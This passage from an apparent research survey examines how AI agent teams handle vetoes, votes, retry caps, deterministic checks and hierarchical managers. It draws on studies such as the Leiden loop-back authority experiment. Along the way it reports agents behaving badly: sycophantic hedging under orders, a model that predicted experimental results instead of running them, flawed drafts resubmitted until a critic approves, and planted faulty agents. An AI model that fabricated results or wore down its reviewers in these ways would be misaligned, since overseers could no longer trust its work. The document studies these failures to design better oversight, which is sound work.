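| Violation made compliant | 27 | 47 |
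| Suboptimal proposal made optimal | 0 | 30 |
| Suboptimal proposal turned into a violation | 0 | 5 |

Qwen kept every proposal that met the constraint, but also kept 19 of the 48 that violated it. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, three of them with options that broke the constraint, and neither model ever escalated.

With this form, Mistral's break-even share is 30/(48 + 30), or 38%, up from 6.6% on the original form. A designer who changes the reviewer's prompt should therefore measure the reviewer's effects again before deciding how much authority to give it. Asking for more evidence didn't reliably help either. When the form also required the recommended option's total distance, Qwen found the best option less often, while Mistral found it more often but also broke the constraint more often.

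The experiment was narrow in scope. The tasks were synthetic, with seven options in a table, and the models were small and compressed to run on one computer. The program that checked the evidence had complete data and made no mistakes, so it could have found every violation without a reviewer. In real work, an evidence gate is most useful when a fault, such as a duplicated payment in a long ledger, is hard to find but easy to confirm. Ali points out that if the constraint leaves something out, the gate will reliably protect the wrong objective.

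Under both rules, the reviewer could replace a proposal but couldn't send it back, so neither was a plain veto. Ali suggests, but did not test, letting reviewers act alone on verifiable violations and sending other improvements to a vote, a person or a process that uses more resources.

### What an objection must contain

A critic can block an agent's output on weaker evidence than it would need to replace it, because a mistaken block usually causes a delay, while a mistaken replacement puts the critic's error into the final result. Requiring evidence before a veto counts puts the burden of proof on the objector, a burden Thiokol's engineers could not meet before the Challenger launch. That requirement is reasonable when a critic would otherwise rewrite a correct invoice, but dangerous when the veto would block an irreversible step.

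At Apache, a foundation whose volunteers develop open-source software, one qualified voter can veto a change to the code, and nobody can override that veto. The voter must give a technical justification, such as a security risk or a loss of performance, but doesn't have to prove it. A veto without a justification doesn't count.

Apache's voters can object to a change without blocking it, as could voters using the ballot that Bouton and colleagues studied. A vote of −0.9 means the voter really dislikes the change but won't block it.

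Objections based on predicted harm are harder to judge, but Holacracy, a system for running organisations with written rules and roles, has a test for them. According to Cowan's *Raising Valid Objections*, such an objection is valid if the proposal would necessarily cause the harm, or if it might and the group couldn't adapt before significant harm resulted. Cowan regrets having told groups to ask whether an objector knows the harm will occur or is only anticipating it, because the question has probably done more harm than good. Under the test, an uncertain objection can stop a rocket launch but not an internal draft that someone can correct next week.

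### Submitting the same flaw again

In the example of three independent critics with vetoes, a bad draft has a 2.7% chance of passing. If the flaw survives every revision and the critics judge each version afresh, the chance that it passes at least once in four submissions is

$$1-(1-0.027)^4\approx 10.4\%$$

Resubmission also helps good drafts, raising their probability of passing from 72.9% to 99.5% over four submissions. A single majority vote passes 97.2% of good work and 21.6% of bad, so the veto with retries makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it takes extra rounds.

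But each rejection makes a later approval less convincing. The next table assumes that one draft in ten is bad and that revisions make no important changes.

| Approved on submission | Share of approved drafts that are bad |
|---|---|
| First | 0.4% |
| Second | 1.5% |
| Third | 5.0% |
| Fourth | 16.0% |

These figures lead to a rule for when to stop. Let *g* and *b* be the chances that a good and a bad draft pass a single submission. Approval on submission *m* justifies release only if

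$$\kappa\,\frac{b}{g}\left(\frac{1-b}{1-g}\right)^{m-1}<1$$

where κ is again the cost-weighted odds that the work is bad. For the internal summary, with a κ of 0.33, the left side stays below 1 until the fifth submission. For the regulatory filing, with a κ of 11, it is 0.41 on the first submission and 1.48 on the second. An approval after one rejection is then too weak to justify sending the filing, unless the revision probably fixed something. If each revision repairs half the flawed drafts, the chance of releasing a flaw within four submissions falls from 10.4% to about 5%.

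Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in code. They had models write up to 200 programs per task and accepted the first that passed a limited set of tests. An accepted program earned one point if it was correct and lost between zero and eight points if it was faulty, depending on the setting. Even ignoring the cost of computing, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard and produce more faulty programs that pass. When a faulty program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best limit for a weak model could be zero attempts.

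However, asking a model the same question again often produces the same verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked each of two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's usual choice, but the rate varied widely between questions. One model never changed its verdict on eight questions, and the other never did on ten. Each model also had eight questions on which it went against its usual choice more than 20% of the time.

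A critic that rejects a draft four times in five has a 59% chance of approving it at least once in four submissions. If the critic always rejects the draft, resubmitting it achieves nothing. Retries therefore mainly let through flaws that the critic is unsure about. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, so the verdicts were probably less stable than they would be for an obvious fault. Li and Hai found that repeated verdicts from one model were almost identical.

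A revision can change the verdict without fixing the flaw. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference where a model revised rejected papers in response to model-written reviews. By the third round, the reviewers had accepted every AI-written paper. Human annotators compared 22 of these papers with their revisions and found improvement on 81 of the 174 issues that editing could have fixed, or 47%. Li and colleagues take this as support for the higher scores, and the revisions evidently did some good. But editing could not fix the papers' experimental results, which the model that wrote them had predicted instead of running the experiments.

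### Retry caps, fixed criteria and remembered objections

A retry cap limits both the expense and the number of chances for a flaw to slip through. *SciDER* (2026), a system that automates data-based research, allows each agent two retries by default, so that endless rejections don't stall the work. The designer also has to decide what happens at the cap. *MECA* (2026), a system that proposes mathematical conjectures, abandons an item when its repair or replacement budget runs out, under the rule that running out "never weakens the acceptance gate". If a team instead releases the last draft when retries run out, a writer can get past any veto by resubmitting until the cap is reached.

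The cap shouldn't be so low that it cuts off useful revision. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into a language that a computer can check. Its reviewer accepted only 3 of 14 sections at the first attempt, and the rest within four rounds. The reviewer's acceptance doesn't show that the translations were right.

Some faults call for a different plan instead of another draft. *AppliedScientist* (2026) used a model to classify why reviewers had rejected 500 papers. Problems with execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, accounted for 48%, problems with the idea for 35%, and both for the other 17%. Automated revision often resolved criticisms of execution but rarely changed a verdict on novelty or significance. A critic could therefore label its rejections so that a faulty plan goes straight back to the planner, before the writer wastes its retries.

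Fixed acceptance criteria also stop the critic from finding something new to object to each time. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts) and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. In a single review, the model found an average of 2.6 errors per piece and raised 5.2 false alarms. In a second round, when it could see its earlier questions and the author's answers, it found 0.37 more errors per piece and raised 3.2 more false alarms. Some false alarms may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted.

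Nobody revised the work between these rounds, so the experiment measures only the effect of rereading. The results suggest that later reviews should check the earlier objections and the parts that changed. A critic could still raise a new objection to unchanged text, but should need stronger evidence to do so.

For this to work, someone has to record the objections. MECA's critics write one list of all the blocking faults and tie it to a specific version of the work. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a method for checking code, freezes the work during review and requires a new review after any edit. Otherwise, a writer could satisfy the second critic by undoing what the first had approved.

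Research review boards have had to consider whether a new reviewer should know about an earlier refusal. In March 2002 the FDA (2002) asked for comments on whether sponsors and investigators should have to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *irbs spotlight*, the aim was to discourage sponsors from looking for a friendlier board after meeting opposition. *Under scrutiny* quotes a hospital official who wanted boards to know when others shared their concerns, while opponents replied that nobody had data showing such shopping was a problem. The FDA withdrew the proposal in 2006.

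A team of agents can easily keep a complete record, but a critic that knows about an earlier rejection may simply repeat it. One solution is for the original critic to check whether its objection still applies, while another critic reviews the new version without seeing the objection. The first critic needs only a short list of past findings. In Song's pilot test, reviewers who saw the full exchange with the author sometimes criticised the author's answers instead of the work.

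### Conflicting vetoes, deadlock and appeal

Two vetoes can make approval impossible. Suppose a compliance critic rejects any summary without the legal warnings, a clarity critic rejects any summary longer than a page, and the warnings alone fill a page. If the critics review in turn, the writer fixes one objection and triggers the other until it reaches the retry cap. Collecting every objection before each revision exposes the conflict in the first round.

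Ranking the acceptance criteria settles many of these conflicts in advance. Ali's tasks ranked the constraint first, so only options that met it could count as the best overall. In the example, the clarity critic could ask for the shortest summary that includes the warnings, but could not block that summary for being longer than a page. If neither criterion has priority, a person should decide which one to relax and rewrite it, so that the next draft doesn't meet the same conflict.

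The rules also need a default for disputes that nobody resolves. At Apache, a vetoed change stays out of the code until every objector withdraws. For less contentious matters, the foundation uses *lazy consensus*, under which someone announces a plan and goes ahead if nobody objects within, say, three days. Lazy consensus is the reverse of Toyota's andon rule, and in a team of agents it suits only steps that are easy to undo.

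Apache doesn't allow vetoes on releases. A release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. This is probably because individual changes were already open to a veto, and a veto on the release would let one late objector hold back everyone's accepted work. The same rule would be risky for a team whose earlier critics each saw only part of the work, because some errors appear only when the parts are combined.

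An appeal against a veto can check the stated reason without repeating the whole review. Under Apache's *PMC Voting Procedures*, the chair may declare a veto invalid if the reason for it is invalid. When an AI critic casts the veto, a program could check some of the reasons. If the critic rejects an invoice because it has no total and the program finds the total, the objection fails. A dispute over judgment should go to a reviewer, ideally a human, who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

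An appeal body that can only advise may help the parties agree, but it can't end a deadlock if they don't. For example, the Apache Incubator helps new projects join the Apache Software Foundation, and a project's mentors can seek guidance from the Incubator's management committee when consensus breaks down, but the committee's role is advisory.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, avoids this kind of deadlock by not giving individuals a veto. Resnick describes its "rough consensus" as requiring the group to address every issue but not necessarily to accommodate it, so a lone objector can't block a standard forever. This rule suits design choices on which competent critics may reasonably differ. It is too weak for a hard limit such as a budget, because the group could discuss the breach and carry on.

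### When a program should hold the veto

For a limit like that, the critic can be replaced by a *deterministic check*, a program that applies a fixed rule and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Models give less reliable verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automated verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In a different test, another model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

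A program also gives the same verdict when the same work is resubmitted, so a flaw it can detect won't pass on a later try. But if the program wrongly rejects good work, resubmitting it won't help.

Maat (Elina, 2026) is a program that checks what one agent passes to the next against a written contract, which sets terms such as a maximum payout or an approved discount. Elina planted faults in six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. In one case, Maat stopped a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810.

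The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. An audit then found that the scoring had counted some false alarms as successes. Elina reviewed all 94 cases in which Maat had stopped the work. In 45 it had caught a planted fault, in 13 a real fault that nobody had planted, and in one the agent had rightly escalated. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms.

All 35 came from faults in the validator. In 22 cases, failures left over from earlier trials had switched it to its strictest setting, where it required a source for the data but failed to detect the sources the agents had given. In eight, it treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing data. If false alarms count as failed work, the workflows did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six domains.

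Faults like these are easy to blame on the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the automated checks for a set of programming tasks. Its researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one. Twenty-four rejected correct work, and two let incorrect work through.

Many broken checks are easy to detect. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checks written by language models and found that between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every example, good or bad. A designer can find such checks by running each one on a few pieces of work known to be good.

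A deterministic check is therefore better suited to hold a veto when the rule is exact, the program has access to the relevant data, and someone has tested the check on both good and bad work. It suits rules about missing fields, spending limits and figures that must stay the same from one agent to the next. A false explanation that breaks no written rule would pass, so a model or a person still has to judge it. Such checks also add less when agents already go back to the original requirements themselves. In Elina's software workflow, where agents often did this, the corrected gain was only 0.8%.

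Elina recommends starting a new contract in a mode that records violations without stopping the work. The operator can then count how many warnings were false before giving the check a veto.

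## How authority changes the agents under it

A rejection filters finished work, but it also requires the agent that wrote the draft to respond. What the agent writes next may depend on who rejected the draft and whether it has to obey that reviewer.

Many teams of AI agents have a manager with *loop-back authority*, meaning it can send work back and the worker must revise it. This combines a veto with an order, but is weaker than an override because the worker still writes the new version. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested how this power affects the work.

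### The Leiden experiment

The Leiden University experiment used teams of five agents to write business reports about gaming laptops, based on product specifications and customer reviews from Amazon. A researcher collected the data, an analyst looked for patterns and the causes of complaints, a writer produced the report, and a critic checked its claims against the sources. A manager passed the work from one agent to the next.

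A flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report per laptop on the same 43 laptops, for a total of 86. For each laptop, Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned models to the roles from a pool of five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same assignment for both teams. Both teams' workers also had the same prompts, tools and data.

In the hierarchical team, the manager could return work up to twice, with instructions on what to fix. In the flat team, the manager could only comment, and its prompt stated that it had no authority to reject anything. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring an order, so any obedience came from the model itself.

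The five models then rated every report from 1 to 5. *Utility* is the average rating for practical recommendations, analysis of causes and strategic depth, and *writing clarity* is the average for structure, coherence and conciseness. In the table, *d* is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| | Flat | Hierarchical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
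| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 | *d* = 0.42, *p* = 0.009 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 | *d* = 0.34, *p* = 0.030 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 | 53% more |
| Words per report | 1,036 | 1,046 | Could be chance |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 | 51.5% more |
| Seconds taken | 210 | 282 | 34% more |

The flat teams scored higher on both measures of quality, though by less than a tenth of a point on each. Most of the gap came from strategic depth and conciseness. The hierarchical teams' reports were not longer, but they contained more words such as "may", "could" and "possible", about six per report instead of four.

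### What happened to the drafts

The logs contain every draft, so Agachan and colleagues could see when the extra hedging appeared. The hierarchical writer's first draft had 3.6 hedging words per thousand and the flat team's had 3.3, a difference small enough to be chance. Vocabulary variety and length did not differ reliably either.

The writer produced a second draft in 31 of the 43 hierarchical runs. Hedging words rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per thousand, and the report grew by 38 words on average. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier text, and none was a substantial rewrite. The writers mostly kept their analysis, but softened some claims and added qualifications.

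Agachan and colleagues attribute this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to go along with whoever corrects them. On this account, the writer treats an order to revise as a demand to sound less certain, even if the order contains no new information.

Reports also scored about 0.14 points lower for clarity for each revision the manager ordered. This is weaker evidence, because managers presumably sent back the worst work. The flat teams' reports on the same laptops suggest that some products were harder to write about. Those reports had 3.7 hedging words per thousand for laptops on which the hierarchical manager had stepped in, and 2.0 for the others. The drop in clarity per revision ordered is also half as large without three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision and the limit blocked it.

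Comparing successive drafts from the same run avoids this problem, but the judges rated only the finished reports. The experiment therefore shows that the gap in hedging opened during revision, but it is only an inference that the gap in quality did too. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones. That fits the inference, but 11 pairs are too few to settle it.

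### Was it the authority or the revision?

Agachan and colleagues describe the two teams as differing in a single link of authority, but according to their supplement, the managers' prompts differed in three connected ways. The flat team's manager could not send work back, had to follow a fixed sequence, and reviewed only the latest output instead of everything the team had produced.

The fixed sequence is the biggest complication. In the flat team, the run ended after the critic commented, so the writer never acted on the comments and every report was a first draft. The experiment compared reports revised under orders with unrevised ones, so it can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of revision. A writer that received the same objections as suggestions might have hedged just as much.

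Testing a third kind of team, in which the writer sees the objections and chooses whether to act on them, could separate the two effects. Agachan and colleagues list negotiation between equals as a follow-up. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that compulsory revision made these reports slightly worse.

The extra hedging may also have been justified, in which case the critic was doing its job of preventing overconfident claims. Suppose a writer claims, based only on two angry reviews, that a laptop overheats because of a badly designed fan. If the critic objects and the writer changes this to "may overheat because of the fan", the sentence is better. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that counting words cannot distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion, and they did not measure whether the reports' analytical claims were true.

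### How firm are the scores?

The judges agreed poorly on absolute scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was between 0.08 and 0.17 for clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for utility. This was partly because GPT-5.4 gave much lower marks than the other judges. A consistently harsh judge has little effect here, because it gives lower marks to both reports in a pair.

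The utility result is fairly robust. All five judges rated the flat reports higher on average, and the difference remains significant whichever judge is left out. The clarity result is less robust. GPT-5.4 rated the flat reports lower on average, and the *p*-value rises above 0.05 if any one of three other judges is left out or if the test uses only the ranks of the differences.

Two people also compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, excluding one tie. One rater chose it 14 times out of 20 and the other 7 times out of 19, so the human ratings don't show which team's reports were better.

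A program checked whether the reports gave the right memory, processor, price and other specifications. It found no errors in 85 of the 86 reports, so they barely differed in factual accuracy and a manager had almost no room to improve it.

Agachan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and harms it when the manager can only offer an opinion. They did not test the first half of this rule, because the only component a program could verify had no errors to correct. They recommend triggering revision when a check fails or a section is missing, rather than relying on a manager's general impression of quality. The advice is sensible and resembles an evidence gate, but the experiment did not compare the two triggers.

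The Isotopes invoice case gives the rule some outside support. The code critic pointed to a missing field, the writer added it, and anyone could check that it was there. A writer told to "make the analysis deeper" has much less to act on.

### When one member is faulty

Earlier research had favoured hierarchies, at least for coping with an unreliable member. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team produce errors and measured how much the team's results suffered. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to notice, or altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages.

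They tested six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o: two linear, two flat and two hierarchical. In the linear systems, each agent passed its work to the next. In the flat ones, the agents talked back and forth as equals. In the hierarchical ones, a judge or critic was above the workers. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

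| Structure | Average loss with a faulty agent |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% |
| Flat | 10.5% |
| Linear | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same with both models and both kinds of fault. The average loss was largest in programming, at 22.6%, and smallest in translation, at 4.7%. One linear and one flat system ran only the programming task, which may exaggerate the differences between structures.

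Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchies coped better because the agent at the top saw several versions of an answer and could choose a sound one. If so, much of the benefit came from having a second worker on the same task. In the linear systems only one agent wrote the code, so there was no other version to use when that code was faulty. A flat team of three workers who voted would also have had several versions, but the study did not include such a team.

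The comparison favours the hierarchy because the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or debater, and never the judge or critic at the top. One of the hierarchical systems had two debaters and a judge. If all three are equally likely to be faulty, and a faulty debater causes a 5.5% loss, the system's average loss would exceed the flat teams' 10.5% once a faulty judge caused a loss of more than about 20.5%. This assumes that flat teams lose the same amount whichever member is faulty. A judge that always picks the wrong answer could easily cause a loss that large.

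Huang and colleagues told each agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector that could correct messages in transit. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in two systems with weaker structures, one linear and one flat. The inspector could override messages but did not manage the other agents, so a team can gain resilience without a general chain of command.

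### A team organised like a company

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organises agents in a hierarchy with a company's job titles. A chief executive and two other executives plan the work and decide which agents to use. A drafter answers the question, usually with a reviewer and sometimes a specialist. A solutions officer then writes the answer in the required form, and a compliance officer checks its format. In the flat version, the executives, drafter, reviewer, specialist and solutions officer discuss the question as equals.

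The teams answered questions from three benchmarks. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. MuSR requires drawing conclusions from long stories such as murder mysteries. MuSR scores are the percentage of correct answers. Scores on the other two benchmarks measure how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

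| Task | Model | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 34.0 |

The hierarchy did better in seven of the nine comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, and used between 46% and 79% fewer tokens. Both results are the opposite of those in Leiden. Token use differed because authority in Leiden added rounds of revision to a short fixed sequence, while in Wang and colleagues' system it replaced a discussion among seven agents.

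The hierarchical teams' large gain on SQuAD 2.0 came partly from declining to answer more often. On questions without an answer, the flat teams declined at most 3% of the time, and the hierarchical teams between 19% and 37%. If half the questions had no answer and every correct refusal earned full marks, refusals would account for about 10 of GPT-5 mini's 35-point gain and 18 of GPT-OSS-120B's 32-point gain. Some of the rest may come from shorter answers, because extra words lower the score and the last agent in the hierarchy was responsible for the form of the answer.

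On SQuAD 2.0, the strictest settings limited interaction between agents and used less than half the tokens, yet scored nearly as well as the more generous ones. More review therefore doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the results, and it is hard to attribute them to any particular power, such as the reviewer's right to ask for a revision.

### A leader who can overrule the majority

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that flat teams of AI agents performed better than hierarchical ones. The agents were small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that answered questions about common sense, strategy and social situations, and classified hateful posts. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered separately, read one another's answers, revised their own and took a majority vote. In the hierarchical teams,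 a leader gave each agent its own instructions, read the replies and decided alone, even if the majority disagreed.

The flat teams were more accurate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. With the Qwen model, for example, they scored 85% on the common-sense questions, while the hierarchical teams scored 75%. The exception was Mistral's model on hateful posts, where the hierarchical teams scored 41% and the flat teams scored 36%.

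The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Flat teams lead by an average of 9.5 points in its accuracy scores for the questions on social situations, but the statistical test for the same task lists 0.89. Muralidharan and colleagues found a significant difference on common sense and strategy but not on the two social tasks.

The earlier example of three independent judges shows why such a leader might reduce accuracy. If each judge is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. A leader that overrules the majority with its own opinion needs to be right more often than that, and a leader running on the same model as its subordinates probably won't be. If the agents share errors, the majority's advantage over a single agent shrinks, but that doesn't make the leader more accurate.

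The leader also gave the subordinates different instructions, which made their answers less comparable. One agent might look for unusual cases while another looked for the most likely answer. This could help a good leader who combines what they find, but it makes simply counting their answers less useful.

### A coordinator who assigns the roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising up to 256 agents on invented business tasks, such as planning a change to a company's security system. In the centralised arrangement, one agent read the task and assigned everybody a role, and the others then worked in parallel. In the sequential arrangement, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the earlier ones had produced before choosing its own role or sitting out.

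An AI judge scored the results between 0.25 and 1. With 16 agents on tasks with several phases, the sequential teams did better with all three models tested.

| Model | Sequential | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

But in a pilot with eight agents, the teams with full freedom scored lowest. The sequential teams scored 0.724 and the coordinator's teams 0.640. Agents that chose their roles simultaneously, knowing only which roles everyone had taken on earlier tasks, scored 0.503. They couldn't see one another's choices, so they duplicated work.

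Dochkina also reports that weaker models need more structure. When eight agents organised themselves freely instead of taking fixed roles, Claude's score rose from 0.574 to 0.594, while GLM-5's fell from 0.574 to 0.519. GLM-5 still did better in the sequential arrangement than under a coordinator, which suggests that the structure need not come from a coordinator.

The coordinator assigned work before anyone had done any, and the paper does not describe it as rejecting results. The sequential agents also had more information because they could read finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel and could not. The comparison is good evidence for letting agents see earlier results, but it provides little evidence about vetoes or compulsory revision.

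### Why the studies disagree

The five studies gave the agent at the top very different powers.

| Study | What the higher agents could do | What the other teams did | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agachan and colleagues | Order a revision | Wrote one draft | Flat teams |
| Huang and colleagues | Judge or criticise the workers' answers | Exchanged messages, or passed work along a line | Hierarchy, with a faulty worker |
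| Wang and colleagues | Plan the work, choose the agents and write the final answer | Discussed as equals | Hierarchy, in 7 of 9 comparisons |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Give instructions and decide alone | Took a majority vote | Flat teams, in 15 of 16 comparisons |
| Dochkina | Assign roles | Chose their own roles | Sequential teams, then the coordinator's |

Agachan and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the split, with hierarchies doing well on short answers that a manager can check and flat teams on open-ended or social questions. The results from Muralidharan and colleagues don't fit this explanation. Their tasks all had an answer key, yet flat teams had a significant lead on common sense and strategy, but not on the social tasks. MuSR also has definite answers, but two of the three models did worse on it under Wang and colleagues' hierarchy.

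A narrower version of the idea fits the results better, namely that hierarchies may help where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The manager doesn't have the answer key that the researcher uses to mark the test. On SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, however, the manager can check whether the passage supports the answer. A common-sense question comes with no passage, and a murder mystery requires the manager to work out the solution again. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and with so few studies it is easy to find a pattern that fits by chance.

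Faulty agents only partly explain why the studies disagree about whether hierarchy helps. They account for the advantage Huang and colleagues found in having someone choose between workers, but Wang and colleagues found an advantage without planting any faults. Weak models don't explain the disagreement either, because Llama 3.1 8B gained from the hierarchy on two of Wang and colleagues' three tasks, while models of similar size did worse under a leader in Muralidharan and colleagues' tests.

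The most likely explanation is that "hierarchy" means something different in each study. Every comparison changed several things at once, including who saw what, how many agents took part and how the team reached its final answer. Even the Leiden experiment, by far the most controlled, changed whether any revision took place. A designer can learn something from these results about each power, but not whether hierarchy is good. Choosing between independent versions helps when one worker is faulty. Overruling a majority helps only if the leader is better than the majority. Ordering a revision when there is no specific fault to fix seems to produce padding.

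### Deference to a title

An agent can influence others without formal power. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, such as "Judge", "Leader" or "Expert". Only the title changed between versions. The first agent gave its opinion before hearing the other's, and the two then alternated for 12 turns.

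The table shows how often the first agent agreed with its titled partner's initial choice on 80 pairs of texts, before they talked and after four turns.

| Partner's title | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | DeepSeek R1, before | DeepSeek R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 86.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| Leader | 62.5% | 68.8% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Expert | 70.0% | 76.3% | 82.5% | 92.5% |

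Most of the change happened within four turns, and agreement then stayed roughly level. Titles that suggested knowledge or personal respect tended to have more influence than those that suggested formal office. A partner had this influence only when it had a definite preference, not when it declared the two texts equally good.

Some of the agreement with agents given titles of authority would probably arise between any two agents that talk for long enough. Choi and colleagues found that the agents with titles mostly held their positions while the others were flexible, so an agent may prevail because it doesn't change its position. They chose a task without right answers to isolate the influence of authority, so the experiment can't show whether deference made the verdicts worse.

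*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that describing an agent's experience can lead other agents into error, even when no prompt tells them to follow it. Five agents handled clinical cases one after another, and the third gave a recommendation that conflicted with medical guidelines. In some runs, the prompts for the last two agents described the third agent's experience but also warned that authorities can be wrong. The team was always wrong with this description and made no errors without it, although the bad recommendation was the same.

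A designer can reduce this risk with little effort by describing a critic's job instead of its rank. If the writer is told that the critic "checks the totals against the invoices", it learns what the critic knows, whereas the
description "senior financial expert" may lead it to accept objections about anything. The designer could also let the writer dispute an objection, with a reason, so that revision isn't its only acceptable response.

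### Lost objections and errors at the top

Deference also hides disagreement from anyone who reads only the final verdicts. If one critic notices a wrong figure but a "lead reviewer" talks it out of objecting, the record shows two approvals that look like independent evidence that the work is sound. With DeepSeek R1, the two agents in the Leader condition ended up agreeing on more than 90% of pairs, so a count after the discussion would have shown very little dissent. Recording each verdict before the critics talk preserves an objection even if the critic later drops it.

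A powerful agent can also overrule the majority when a minority is right, as AgentAuditor often did, but its developers had trained it on such cases. An ordinary agent given the title of leader has the same power but lacks the skill that comes from this training.

However skilled the leader is, its own mistakes are the hardest to correct because the agents that might notice them defer to it. An AI team can guard against this by having a critic report its objection directly to a person when the leader dismisses it, much as a first officer can challenge a captain.

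Dividing the powers limits the damage a bad manager can do. If the manager can order a revision but can't release work that a critic has rejected, its errors mostly waste time and add padding. If it can also approve the work over the critic's objection, a single mistaken judgment can let a fault through.

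## Testing the arrangement

A designer can compare a veto with a vote by showing the critics work of known quality and storing their verdicts. The stored verdicts show how often each rule would block good work or pass bad work. They can't show what happens when a writer revises rejected work, so testing that requires a live trial.

### Building the test set

The test set needs both sound and flawed work, because a critic that rejects everything will catch every error, and accepting sound work proves little about whether a critic can catch errors. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) describes a program that checks sequences of software calls. At the first attempt it caught only 57–80% of planted errors, but in the final test it caught 98% and accepted all 45 valid sequences.

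The easiest way to get flawed work is to plant one known mistake, a *seeded error*, in a copy of a sound draft. *Tricky²* (2026) describes how to do this with a language model. The model adds exactly one bug of a listed type, leaves comments and formatting alone, and records where the bug is. A designer should still check the copy for giveaways, because *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that a model inserting errors often wrote in the text that it was making a mistake.

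Some errors in the test set should be visible to only one critic. For a team that writes sales reports, these could be a faulty formula for the code critic, a figure that differs from the source for the data critic, and an answer to the wrong question for the intent critic. Without such errors, the critics would look more interchangeable than they are, and the test would favour a vote. The set should also include omissions, which *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found harder for both people and models to detect than contradictions or fabrications.

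Good seeded errors are hard to produce. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of scientific papers with planted errors, kept only about 5% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote. At that rate, 300 usable errors take about 6,000 attempts. The errors that survived were harder to find than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is safer to use more than one model to write them. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, planted bugs in machine learning software and then tested which ones made the results worse. This test is needed because a seeded error that does no harm causes sound work to be labelled as faulty.

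### Do seeded errors predict real ones?

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) directly compared how often models miss real and artificial bugs. Twelve models reviewed code for digital circuits, including 42 designds for which Mahmud had both a real bug, written by a language model, and an artificial one, made by changing a single operation. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). The artificial bugs may have been easier to catch because a swapped operator stands out more than a language model's mistake in code that looks right.

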